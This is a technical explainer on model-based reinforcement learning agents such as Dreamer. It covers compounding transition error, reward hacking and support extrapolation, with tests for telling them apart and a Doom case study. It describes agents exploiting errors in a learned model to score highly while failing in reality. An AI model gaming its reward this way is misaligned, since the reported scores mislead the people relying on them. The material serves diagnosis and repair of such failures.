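# Compounding error, reward hacking and support extrapolation in reinforcement learning with a learned model

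## How an agent is trained inside a learned model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, uses a numerical reward to learn which actions to take. Many methods let the agent try out its actions in the environment itself, which may be a video game or a physical robot. In model-based reinforcement learning, a neural network learns from recorded experience how the environment responds to actions, and the agent practises on the network's predictions, so it needs less experience in the environment itself. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues tested Dreamer, an agent of this kind, on 20 control tasks with camera images as input (*Dream to Control*, 2019). Dreamer scored an average of 823 after 5 million steps in the environment, while the best agent without a learned model scored 786 after 100 million.

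Because the model's predictions contain errors, an agent can score well in the model and badly in reality. Small errors in the predicted states can add up over a sequence of predictions. The agent can find states whose reward the model overestimates. It can also try actions missing from the recorded experience, for which the predictions are little better than guesses.

### States, actions and returns

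The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then pays a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives, for each state, a probability for each action. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

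$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.997 for DreamerV3. A reward 100 steps ahead then counts 74% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps ahead about 5% as much. Training is a search for a policy with a high expected return.

### The parts of the agent

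DreamerV3 is still a common reference point. For example, *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on quadrotor control, treats it as the representative framework for training from a learned model. Agents like DreamerV3 have five parts that are relevant here.

| Part | Input | Output | Source of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Observation, plus what the agent retains from earlier steps | Latent state | Recorded experience |
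| Transition model | Latent state and action | Next latent state | Recorded experience |
| Reward head | Latent state, in some agents also the action | Reward | Recorded experience |
| Critic | Latent state | Discounted sum of future rewards | Mostly imagined rollouts |
| Actor | Latent state | Action | Imagined rollouts |

The encoder turns a real image into a latent state, a compact vector that stands in for the full observation. The transition model predicts the next latent state without using the next image, which lets the agent look ahead. Because no prediction step requires an image, a computer can run thousands of imagined sequences in parallel. Dreamer also has a decoder, which reconstructs the image from the latent state. This forces the latent state to keep information about the scene, but the actor can train without the decoder.

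The designs differ in small ways that matter for diagnosis. Dreamer's reward head takes only the latent state as input, while the reward head in TD-MPC2, a related agent described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also takes the action. DreamerV3 adds a network that predicts whether the episode continues. To help in environments where rewards are hard to predict, it also trains the critic partly on recorded trajectories, with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for imagined ones, but it trains the actor only on imagined trajectories.

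### One training cycle

A Dreamer run starts with a few episodes of random actions, which form the first dataset. The program then repeats this cycle:

1. It draws a batch of recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards.
2. The encoder turns the observations into latent states. The program adjusts the encoder, transition model and reward head so that their predictions fit the recorded sequences better.
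3. From each of these latent states the program starts an imagined rollout. The actor picks an action, the transition model predicts the next latent state, the actor picks an action for that state, and so on for $H$ steps. In DreamerV3, $H$ is 16.
4. The reward head predicts a reward for each imagined state, and the critic predicts what will follow after the last one. Together these give a predicted return.
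5. The program changes the actor so that the predicted return rises. It holds the encoder, transition model and reward head fixed while it does so.
6. It moves the critic's predictions towards the predicted returns. Those targets contain the critic's own estimates for later states, which is bootstrapping.
7. After a set number of such updates, the actor runs in the real environment with some random noise in its actions, and the program adds the new experience to the dataset.

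Only the first state of an imagined rollout is based on real data. From the second step on, the transition model takes its own output as input, and no observation corrects its errors. Step 5 prevents the actor from changing the reward head's weights, but the actor can still change which latent states the reward head receives.

The versions of Dreamer carry out step 5 differently. The 2019 version differentiates the predicted return with respect to the actions, through the critic, the reward head and the transition model. The actor therefore follows the gradient of these learned functions, including their errors. *World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that such gradients can lead to behaviour that works only inside the model if the policy visits regions where the transition model is inaccurate. DreamerV3 instead uses the Reinforce estimator, which makes an action more probable if the predicted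 return is above the critic's estimate and less probable if it is below. This avoids differentiating the transition model, but a rollout whose return is overestimated still makes its actions more probable.

### The predicted return and the three failures

For a rollout of $H$ steps, the predicted return is $H$ discounted predicted rewards plus the critic's value at the last state. The labels show where each failure enters:

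$$\hat G_H=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\underbrace{\hat r}_{\text{reward hacking}}\big(\underbrace{\hat s_k}_{\text{compounding error}},\underbrace{a_k}_{\text{support extrapolation}}\big)+\gamma^H\,\underbrace{V}_{\text{support extrapolation}}\big(\underbrace{\hat s_H}_{\text{compounding error}}\big)$$

Here $\hat s_0$ is the latent state that the encoder computed from real data, and the transition model produces each later $\hat s_k$. The actor chooses the action $a_k$, $\hat r$ is the reward head, and $V$ is the critic. If the reward head's only input is the latent state, $a_k$ is not an argument of $\hat r$, but it still affects every later state.

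Compounding error occurs when the transition model makes an error at one step and then predicts the next step from the resulting incorrect state. The distance between imagined and real states can therefore grow along the rollout, even when the one-step error is small.

In reward hacking, the actor learns to reach latent states, or state-action pairs, for which the reward head predicts more reward than the environment would give. The predicted return then rises during training while the real return stays flat or falls.

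Support extrapolation occurs when the actor produces a state-action pair unlike anything in the data, and the transition model, reward head or critic still outputs a prediction for it. The data do not constrain that prediction, so it can be very wrong without the training loss showing it.

Even when rollouts are short, most of the predicted return can come from the critic's term, and the critic learned from other imagined rollouts. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With $\gamma = 0.997$, the true return is about 333. The first 16 rewards contribute just under 16 of that, so the other 318, or 95%, must come from the critic. In practice, Dreamer averages the formula over several rollout lengths up to $H$, so critic estimates from earlier states also contribute.

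These names overlap in the literature. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) applies the term "model exploitation" to errors that accumulate over a rollout and bias decisions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the term more strictly, calling a learned transition model exploitable if some policy $\pi$ beats another policy $\pi'$ in the real environment while $\pi'$ beats $\pi$ in the model. Its definition of reward hacking, taken from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, has the same form, with a true and a substitute reward function in place of the two transition models.

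### Why optimisation favours errors that flatter the actor

The actor tends to adopt plans whose value the model overestimates and reject those whose value it underestimates. It is therefore likely to end up with a plan that the model overestimates, even if the model's errors cancel out over all plans.

Suppose 1,000 plans have the same true value, and each prediction equals that value plus independent normal noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction is correct on average, but the highest of the 1,000 is about 3.2 too high on average, because it is the one with the largest error. The average overestimate is about 1.5 with 10 plans and 4.9 with a million. Searching more plans therefore increases the overestimate, though only slowly when the noise is normal.

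*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis. It showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if all the estimates are unbiased. When an agent is trained in a learned model, this shortfall appears as a return gap, meaning the policy earns less in the real environment than the model predicted.

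This overrating grows with rollout length. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) writes $g(K)$ for the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, which is about 3.2 for $K = 1000$. The paper proves that when $K$ running totals each gain independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ at every step, step $i$ adds $\sigma\,g(K)(\sqrt{i}-\sqrt{i-1})$ to the expected overrating of the highest total. Over $n$ steps this sums to $\sigma\,g(K)\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 plans with 16 noisy predicted rewards each and no discounting, the expected overrating is about $13\sigma$. Noise in the reward head is enough to produce it, even if the transition model does not drift.

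Errors also vary in size, and when they are larger far from the data, selection favours plans that depend on support extrapolation. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 plans lie close to the data, with a prediction noise of 0.1, and the other 100 lie far from it, with a noise of 1. The best-looking plan will then almost always be one of the 100, and its prediction will be about 2.5 too high. With only the 900 plans, the overestimate would be about 0.3. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism in a planner that searches over action sequences. The search concentrates on sequences whose learned error is favourable, and the optimum can lie outside the actions or latent rollouts that the data represent.

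These numbers show the direction of the effect better than its size. Real plans differ in value, and a plan that is much better than the rest will often be chosen because it is better. In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) recomputed some of its figures and confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Similar plans also tend to share their errors, so 1,000 plans may amount to far fewer independent draws. On the other hand, an actor goes through many thousands of updates and is not limited to a fixed list of candidates, which could make the effect larger.

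An error in the model does harm only if it changes which policy looks best, so a model that overrates every policy by the same amount still leads to the right choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are hard to rule out. If the policies being compared include all those that may change over time, then any learned transition model that rates some policies above others, but whose ranking differs from the true one, reverses the order of at least one pair. The theorem does not imply that training will find such a pair, or that the loss would be large if it did.

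Because of the same effect, a high return predicted by the model is weak evidence that the finished actor works. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*. All but two estimated the benefit of a policy with a model fitted to data, a method that gives over-optimistic results.

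### Fixed data and fresh data

Step 7 of the training cycle partly solves this problem. When the actor heads for a region that the model overrates, the real environment supplies the true next states and rewards, and the next round of model fitting uses them. Murphy presents this as a two-player game in which the policy maximises return inside the model and the model minimises its error on the state-action pairs that the policy visits in the real environment. If the model is accurate on those pairs and no other policy would do better inside the model, the policy is close to optimal in the real environment, within a bound.

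Part of that bound depends on how differently the policy that is best in the real environment would behave there and in the model. Fresh data can miss this difference. If the model wrongly predicts that a good region is bad, the actor avoids it and may never collect the data that would correct the error, unless exploration happens to lead there. Fresh data are therefore better at correcting errors that make a region look too good than errors that make it look too bad.

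Correcting wrong predictions takes time. In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues noticed that a reward head and critic with random initial weights could predict large rewards at the start of training, which delayed learning. They initialized the output weights of both networks to zero, which sped up early learning.

New data also does not stop the transition model from running on its own output. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) introduces DWELL, an agent that refreshes its latent model with new real experience throughout training. The paper criticises an earlier system, World-VLA-Loop, which also adds new rollouts to its model's training data. World-VLA-Loop's policy still learns from video that the model generates step by step, and according to the paper it inherits that video's drift over long horizons. This is one research group's assessment of a competing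 method, but it fits the mechanism, because new data can lower the one-step error and the remaining error can still accumulate.

Training on a fixed dataset omits step 7. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define this offline setting as one that uses data collected once, allows no interaction with the environment during training, and deploys the policy only after training ends. The actor can then exploit the same model error that inflates its predicted return throughout training, and the return gap can be detected only when the actor runs in the real environment.

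Offline training can still work. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on recorded play of the video game Minecraft and improved its actor using only imagined rollouts. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game from offline data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its reward head was trained on the same recordings. During imagination training, a penalty limited how far the actor could stray from the data by keeping it close to a frozen copy of itself that had learned to imitate the recorded players.

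### Why it pays to keep the failures apart

All three failures can produce a return gap, and improving the transition model, the obvious response, may not reduce it at all. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contains a small example that illustrates this. Suppose the true reward is 1 for one action and 0 for the other, whatever the state, and the learned reward reverses the two. An actor that always takes the action whose true reward is 0 has a predicted return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 333 at DreamerV3's discount, and a real return of zero. A perfect transition model would not change either number.

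Low prediction error can also mislead in other ways. *VPFlow* (2026) compared a latent model trained to predict the next latent state with one trained to predict value, and found that lower state-prediction error went with worse planning. On one task with image input, the prediction error fell almost to zero but the agent never reached the goal, because the encoder had learned a latent state that was trivial to predict. The architecture lacked the usual safeguards against this collapse, so the result is not evidence against accurate transition models in general, but it does show that falling prediction error is weak evidence that a fix has worked.

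Other remedies also address only part of the problem. Shorter rollouts give transition errors fewer steps to grow, but they don't correct a reward head that predicts too high a reward for the first imagined state, and training values on rollouts that stop early can introduce new errors. A penalty that keeps the actor near the recorded actions reduces support extrapolation, but a long rollout of familiar actions can still drift. Tests that separate these failures are therefore worth running before collecting more data or training a larger model.

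## Finding out which of the three failures is present

The tests that tell the three failures apart are best run in this order, with the cheap checks first:

1. Check that the agent scores its plans on the steps it will carry out, and that its search can find a good plan.
2. Replay the imagined actions in the real environment from the same start, and split the return gap between the transition model and the reward head.
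3. Compare the critic's value at the last imagined state with the return that really follows.
4. Retrain the actor with true transitions, with the true reward, and with both.
5. If two explanations still fit, try the repair for each and see which one removes the error.

### Checking the score first

Some agents use model predictive control to search for actions while they run. The planner compares many sequences of $H$ actions in the model, carries out the first $K$ actions of the sequence with the best score, and then plans again from the new observation. A scoring fault occurs when the score does not reflect what the agent will go on to do, and it can make the agent fail even with an accurate model.

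Vesessook and Yang (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, examined planners that scored each action sequence only by its predicted state at step $H$, although the controller executed only the first $K < H$ steps. Scoring the state after $K$ steps instead fixed the problem on two standard tasks: PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and TwoRoom, in which it has to reach another room through a door. Summing a cost over all the steps helped on a wider set of tasks. On a version of TwoRoom where distances mislead the planner, the best latent score still reached only 26.5% success, while agents that steered by waypoints reached at least 78.8%.

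An example from *LePlanner* (2026) shows how the fault arises. Its controller plans five blocks of actions at a time, and in the example the goal is one block away. One plan approaches slowly, with predicted distances to the goal of 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023 and 0.014. Another arrives at once and stays there, with distances between 0.014 and 0.015. Both end at 0.014, so a loss that counts only the last distance rates them equally, and the controller can put off its arrival again every time it replans. If $D_n$ is the distance left after the $n$-th replan, the measured distances fit

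$$D_{n+1}=c\,D_n+b,\qquad D^*=\frac{b}{1-c}$$

where $D^*$ is the distance at which the agent settles. With the original loss, $c$ was 0.579 and $b$ was 0.041, so the agent settled about 0.097 from the goal, outside the radius that counted as success. Four times as many steps made no difference. A loss that rewarded prompt arrival brought $D^*$ down to about 0.039.

The score can also measure the wrong thing. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model with the real simulator on 16 robot-arm tasks. They kept the rollouts at five steps and scored each candidate by the true distance of the hand and the objects from the target. Success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps ahead. Success with the learned model was 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions would probably have helped very little. Distance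 to a far target is a poor way to score plans when a good plan starts with a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar case in TwoRoom, where planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions did best on the distant goals.

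A planner may also fail because it never tried a good plan. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, tested for this by comparing the model's predicted cost for the planner's choice with its predicted cost for a known solution, such as the recorded actions of a demonstration. If the known solution has the lower cost, the search missed it. Otherwise, more searching is unlikely to help. The known solution had the lower predicted cost in 17 of 20 failures on PushT, but in none of 67 on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Making the search four times larger on Metaworld lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, yet the number of tasks solved went from 45 to 43, as one would expect when the planner tends to select plans that the model overrates.

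The same comparison works for a trained actor. If the model predicts a higher return for a demonstration than for the actor's own behaviour, the actor has not yet found the best policy inside the model, and its training needs attention first. Predicted and real returns can be compared only when they use the same starting states, discount and number of steps. The predicted return is discounted and ends with a critic estimate, while test scores are usually undiscounted sums over whole episodes.

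### Splitting the return gap

The split starts from a real state and the observations that led up to it. The agent imagines a rollout from there and records its actions. The real environment is then reset to the same state, the agent repeats those actions, and the encoder turns the resulting observations into latent states. This gives an imagined and a real sequence of states under identical actions.

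Both the reward head and the true reward rule can score each sequence. Applying the true rule to the imagined states requires a decoder that turns them back into something the rule can read, such as object positions. Suppose the totals over one rollout are as follows:

| | Reward head | True reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imagined states | 12 | 7 |
| Real states | 6 | 4 |

The model predicts 12 and the environment pays 4, so the gap is 8. One way to divide it is to change the states first and the reward second:

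$$12-4=\underbrace{(12-6)}_{\text{transitions: }6}+\underbrace{(6-4)}_{\text{reward head: }2}$$

Changing the reward first gives a different answer:

$$12-4=\underbrace{(12-7)}_{\text{reward head: }5}+\underbrace{(7-4)}_{\text{transitions: }3}$$

Both calculations are correct. They differ because the reward head overrates the real states by 2 and the imagined states by 5. The extra 3 is the interaction between the two errors, $12-6-7+4=3$, which appears only when both the states and the reward head are incorrect. Changing the states first assigns the interaction to the transition model, and changing the reward first assigns it to the reward head.

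If only one order is reported, the choice of order therefore determines which component appears to account for most of the gap. In the example, transitions account for 75% of the gap in one order and 37.5% in the other. The averages, 4.5 for transitions and 3.5 for reward, are a fair summary, but they hide the interaction, so both orders should be reported. A large positive interaction means that the reward head overrates the imagined states more than usual, as one would expect if the actor had steered towards them. A negative interaction means that the two errors partly cancel.

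The closest published parallel is another result by Jia and colleagues, who applied the same cost to the outcome the model predicted and the outcome the simulator reached. On Metaworld, the cost separated successful from failed plans with an AUROC of 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predicted ones. AUROC is the probability that a random success gets a lower cost than a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. The known solutions had a real cost of 0 but a predicted cost of 0.58, while the planner's failing choices had a predicted cost of only 0.32. Jia and colleagues call these "scoring failures", but the error was in the predicted states, not the cost.

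Several details can make the split inaccurate. In a random environment, even two correct rollouts diverge, so each total should be averaged over many replays and reported with its standard error. If the encoder drops information relevant to the reward, the resulting errors on real states will look like errors in the reward head. Some imagined states decode to a blur or an impossible scene, which has no true reward. The split can then be computed only by changing the states first, and the share it assigns to transitions includes an unknown interaction.

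The replay also uses fixed actions, whereas the deployed actor receives real observations and can adjust its actions in response. Running the actor freely from the same start also helps. If the actor earns 6 where the replay earned 4, feedback recovers 2 points of the loss.

### The value at the last state

The critic's value at the end of the rollout needs to be compared separately. Suppose the critic predicts 20 for the last imagined state, and the actor earns 11 when it continues from the last real state, with both figures discounted back to the start. The difference of 9 raises the total gap from 8 to 17.

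An excess of this size is typical of a critic that bootstraps from actions the data never covered, but it does not by itself prove missing support, because the 20 and the 11 refer to different states. If the critic gives 12 for the encoded real state, its own error is only 1, and the other 8 of the 9 points arise because the transition model led to a state that the critic rates higher than the real one.

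The critic also learns mostly from imagined rewards, so it inherits the reward head's errors even for familiar states. At a discount of 0.997, a reward head that overrates every step by just 0.027 produces an excess of about 9. The measured 11 can also be wrong, because there were too few runs or because the runs stopped early. Stopping after 1,000 steps omits about 5% of the value of a constant reward. The critic can also lag behind the actor and still estimate the value of an earlier policy, which may be better or worse than the current one.

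Missing support is a good explanation for the critic's overestimate if it remains when the critic receives encoded real states, the rewards for those states are correct, and the overestimate is concentrated on state-action pairs unlike those in the data.

### The three substitution tests

The split describes only one trained actor. Retraining after a repair would produce a different actor, which might exploit other errors. In the example, the reward head overrates real states by only 2, but an actor trained on true transitions could learn to seek out real states that the reward head overrates by much more. Substitution tests account for this by retraining with a true component in place of a learned one. The measure of success is the new actor's average return in the real environment over several training runs.

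When only the transitions are true, the simulator carries out each action in the rollout, the encoder turns the result into a latent state, and the learned reward head still predicts the reward. The simulator must be able to save and restore its state because rollouts start in the middle of recorded episodes.

When the true reward function replaces only the learned reward model, the learned transition model still produces the states, and the true reward function scores their decoded versions. The actor may then find imagined states that correctly receive a high reward but could never occur.

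When the actor trains on real transitions and real rewards, the rollout length must stay the same. The simulator could run rollouts to the end of the episode without error, but that would also remove the critic's term from the predicted return, so a success could be due to any of the three changes. Alrasheed and colleagues could trace their failures to the score because they kept the five-step rollout when they brought in the simulator.

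| True transitions only | True reward only | Both true | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Works | Errors in the transition model |
| Fails | Works | Works | Errors in the reward head |
| Works | Works | Works | Both errors together; repairing either is enough |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Either error alone is enough; both need repair |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The critic, the score, the search or the actor's training |

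Results outside these patterns, such as an agent that works with one true component but fails with both, suggest either too few training runs or errors that had been cancelling each other. Support extrapolation has no row of its own because it can affect the transition model, the reward head or the critic. When it affects the critic, the agent can fail even with true transitions and rewards.

Two-by-two experiments of this kind are rare. You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, ran one on planners that use a distance to the goal in place of a reward head. They combined learned or true transitions with two costs: the straight-line distance between latent states, or the shortest path through a graph of similar training states. These are the success rates for the most distant goals in TwoRoom and in Cube, a task in which a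 robot arm moves a cube:

| Task | Learned transitions, straight line | True transitions, straight line | Learned transitions, graph | True transitions, graph |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TwoRoom | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |

On Cube, using true transitions raised success by 7 points with the straight-line cost and by 24 with the graph cost. Testing true transitions with only the straight-line cost would therefore have underestimated the damage from prediction errors by more than two thirds. In TwoRoom, true transitions lowered success with the straight-line cost by 5 to 8 points at all three goal distances. The experiment used 100 start-goal pairs and one planner seed, so the small differences are uncertain, but the effect of the cost in TwoRoom is far too large to be chance.

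*IMWM* (2026) reports another planner that barely improved when given the true transitions under the same search budget. Its remaining failures came from search, which is why the check with a known solution comes before the more demanding tests.

Deliberately making a model worse can show whether the diagnosis works. Jia and colleagues stored the weights of one transition model at lower and lower precision, while keeping the PushT environment, tasks and planner the same. Their test attributed 22% of the failures to the model's predictions at full precision, 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. The share should rise in this way if the test detects a worse model. For a second model, predictions became the main cause of failure only at 4 bits.

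### When there is no simulator

A physical robot cannot return to exactly the same state thousands of times, so retraining on true transitions is not possible. A few dozen short replays from nearly the same start may still be feasible, and they are enough for the split.

Recorded data can replace the replays. The transition model generates a sequence of imagined states from a recorded start and the recorded actions, and the encoder produces a second sequence from the observations that actually followed. The reward head's total on each sequence and the total of the recorded rewards are three of the four numbers in the split. People can supply the fourth by labeling decoded imagined states by hand, provided the images are clear enough.

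Kwon, Delavari and Nam made this kind of comparison in the driving simulator CARLA, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*. They trained a small classifier to detect obstacles from latent states. Its AUROC was 0.85 on states computed from observations and fell to 0.71 over 15 imagined steps. The classifier was the same throughout, so the loss came from the transition model. Ensemble disagreement did not reveal the problem. It scored 0.52 as an indicator of obstacles, which is close to chance. The result comes from a single training run.

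Testing the model on recorded actions misses errors on actions that only the new actor would choose, because the data covers all the recorded actions. A good result can therefore rule out rapid growth of errors under familiar actions, but it can't rule out support extrapolation.

The known-solution check also needs no simulator, only a demonstration and the model. Alrasheed and colleagues used a related test on 2,958 recorded episodes of a real robot. They checked whether the model ranked the recorded actions above at least 90% of random alternatives. With a five-step rollout, the model did so only for targets up to five recorded steps ahead, and with some encoders it failed even at one step.

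A low training loss for the reward head cannot replace any of these tests. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) cites a result by Vakalis (2026) that a good fit to the rewards neither shows nor ensures that a model correctly predicts the effects of actions.

### Borderline cases

Some errors fit two of the three failures. For example, seven small transition errors may move an imagined state into a region without data, where the eighth prediction fails completely. That could count as compounding error or support extrapolation. A reward head may also overrate a state because its training data contained no similar state, which could count as reward hacking or support extrapolation.

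A practical rule is to classify an error by the repair that removes it:

- If the error disappears when predictions restart from real states more often, it is compounding error.
- If it disappears when data for the missing state-action pairs enter training, with the rollout length unchanged, it is support extrapolation.
- If the reward head still overrates the states after their data have entered training, and only a change to the head or its inputs helps, it is reward hacking.

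The rule works only if each trial changes one thing, because repairs have side effects. Shorter rollouts reduce compounding error, but they also keep the actor from reaching states where the reward head's predictions are too high. New data for rare actions also make the dataset larger, so a control run should add the same amount of ordinary data. If either of two repairs is enough on its own, the errors interact, and it makes sense to adopt the repair that takes fewer resources.

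Some evidence suggests that labeling a failure in advance is less reliable than trying the repair. Jia and colleagues tested two repairs that use demonstrations, one meant for search failures and one for prediction failures. Among 188 failures that exactly one of the repairs fixed, the label matched the successful repair in 151, compared with about 136 expected from randomly shuffled labels. The labels were informative, but for one of the two models the difference could have been chance. Comparing the repairs' success rates led to the same choice in every setting they tested.

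### A game agent from 2018

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which shares its title with the survey mentioned earlier, describes a well-known failure that looks like reward hacking. The agent played a scenario of the shooter Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counted as solving the task. A transition model learned from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next latent state and whether the agent would die. A small linear actor was then trained entirely inside the model.

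The transition model gave a probability distribution over next states, and a temperature setting controlled how random the sampling was. At low temperature the model nearly always produced the most likely next state. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an actor at each of five temperatures and ran it for 100 episodes in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Return gap |
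|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the actor had an almost perfect score in the model but did worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. In early experiments, some actors learned to move so that fireballs vanished as they formed. An actor that finds a trick to collect reward in the model but fails in the real game seems to fit the description of reward hacking.

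The procedure leads to a different answer. A scoring fault is unlikely, since the score was survival time in both the model and the real environment, and the agent had no critic. There was no ordinary reward head either. Every step survived counted as 1, so the part of the model that predicted death served as the reward head.

At a temperature of 0.10, however, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the actor did. The model's distribution included fireballs, but sampling could not produce them. An agent that faces no fireballs would survive, so the true rule applied to these imagined states would give about the same 2,086. Changing the reward first therefore attributes almost none of the gap to the death predictor and nearly all 1,893 points to the transitions. This split is a reconstruction from Ha and Schmidhuber's description. Changing the transitions first would require the death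 predictor's output on real frames.

The repair rule supports the same conclusion. Raising the temperature removed the gap by changing how the next latent state is drawn, without changing the death predictor. A better death predictor would have made little difference, because the imagined game contained nothing that could kill the agent.

This was a transition error that persisted. Once the model had left out a fireball, it predicted the next state from a scene without one, and kept doing so for 2,100 steps. The actors that made fireballs vanish may have had a different problem. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute such policies to visits to states far from the training data, which would be support extrapolation.

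The table also shows that the return gap can be a misleading target. The gap was smallest at a temperature of 1.30, but the actor trained at 1.15 scored higher in the real game. A higher temperature makes the imagined game harder without making it more accurate, so predicted and real scores can agree because errors cancel. Results varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 556 around the best real score.

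### Tracing a gap to single time steps

The split attributes a gap to components, but to repair a model it can also help to know which time steps of a run caused the loss. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops a method that starts from one failed run in the real environment. The method repeats the run with the model's transition and reward at some time steps and the real ones at the others, and records how the return changes.

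The method divides the gap with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among players. Each player's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. With two players this is the average of the two orders of subtraction, 4.5 and 3.5 in the example above. Here the players are the $T$ time steps of the run. If $f(z)$ is the change in return when the steps in a set $z$ follow the model, step $t$ receives

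$$\phi_t=\sum_{z\,\not\ni\,t}\frac{|z|!\,(T-|z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(z\cup\{t\})-f(z)\big]$$

The number of sets doubles with every additional step, so exact calculation is infeasible for long runs. Li and colleagues first treat each half of the run as a single player. They discard a half that receives almost no credit, cut the remaining parts in two and repeat. A run of 1,750 steps needs 11 rounds. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many steps matter and grows only logarithmically with the run's length.

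In one test, an agent that scored 21 at the video game Pong scored 15 when its screen went black at random moments. Only two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, caused the drop. The first did not lead to a lost point until about step 600, so looking at the frames just before the lost point would have missed it. The method found both, and removing them restored the full score. It needed 28 rollouts for runs of 100 steps and 156 for runs of 3,000. A version without the repeated halving needed 750 rollouts for 100 steps and about 4,200 for 300. When limited to 5,000 rollouts, that version recovered none of the lost score on runs of 1,000 steps or more.

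The method also handles reward errors. In CoinRun, a platform game, Li and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward whenever the agent collected a coin, without changing the image. Comparing predicted and real frames would not reveal this error, but the method identified the affected steps. In another version, gusts of wind cut jumps short, and two of the ten gusts in a 1,000-step run accounted for the entire loss.

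These tests used two versions of a simulator, an unchanged one that stood in for the learned model and an altered one that stood in for reality. It is still unclear whether the method works with a latent transition model, which makes small errors at every step. The recursion relies on there being few harmful steps, and the computation it needs rises quickly if there are many. It also assumes that the important errors all push the return in the same direction. If one error lowers the return by 5 points and another in the same half raises it by 5, the method gives the half no credit and drops it. Li and colleagues suggest a second run on absolute differences, but this would not help when the errors cancel exactly, because the half's net effect is still zero.

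## Measuring how transition errors grow over a rollout

Once the tests above have traced most of a return gap to the transition model, the next step is to find out how the error builds up. The model may already be badly wrong after one step, in which case shorter rollouts do little. Or small errors at each step may compound, in which case shorter rollouts help.

### How one-step errors add up

Let $f$ be the true transition function and $\hat f$ the learned one, and suppose for now that neither involves chance. After one step under the same actions, the imagined and real states differ by the one-step error. From then on there are two sources of error, as Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*: the model is imperfect, and its input is already wrong. Adding and subtracting $\hat f(s_k,a_k)$ separates the two:

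$$\hat s_{k+1}-s_{k+1}=\underbrace{\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k)-\hat f(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{inherited error}}+\underbrace{\hat f(s_k,a_k)-f(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{new one-step error}}$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of the model limits the inherited part. It is the largest factor by which one step of the model can stretch the distance between two states under the same action. If $e_k$ is the distance between the imagined and real states after $k$ steps, and the one-step error is never more than $\epsilon$, then

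$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\epsilon,\qquad e_n\le\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{n-1})$$

The sum equals $(L^n-1)/(L-1)$, or $n$ if $L=1$. A one-step error of 0.01 gives these bounds:

| Steps | $L=0.9$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

With $L=0.9$, the bound never exceeds 0.1 however long the rollout is, because each step shrinks the existing error by 10%, and at 0.1 that reduction equals the new error the step adds. With $L=1.1$, the bound grows without limit. The three models are hard to tell apart after five steps.

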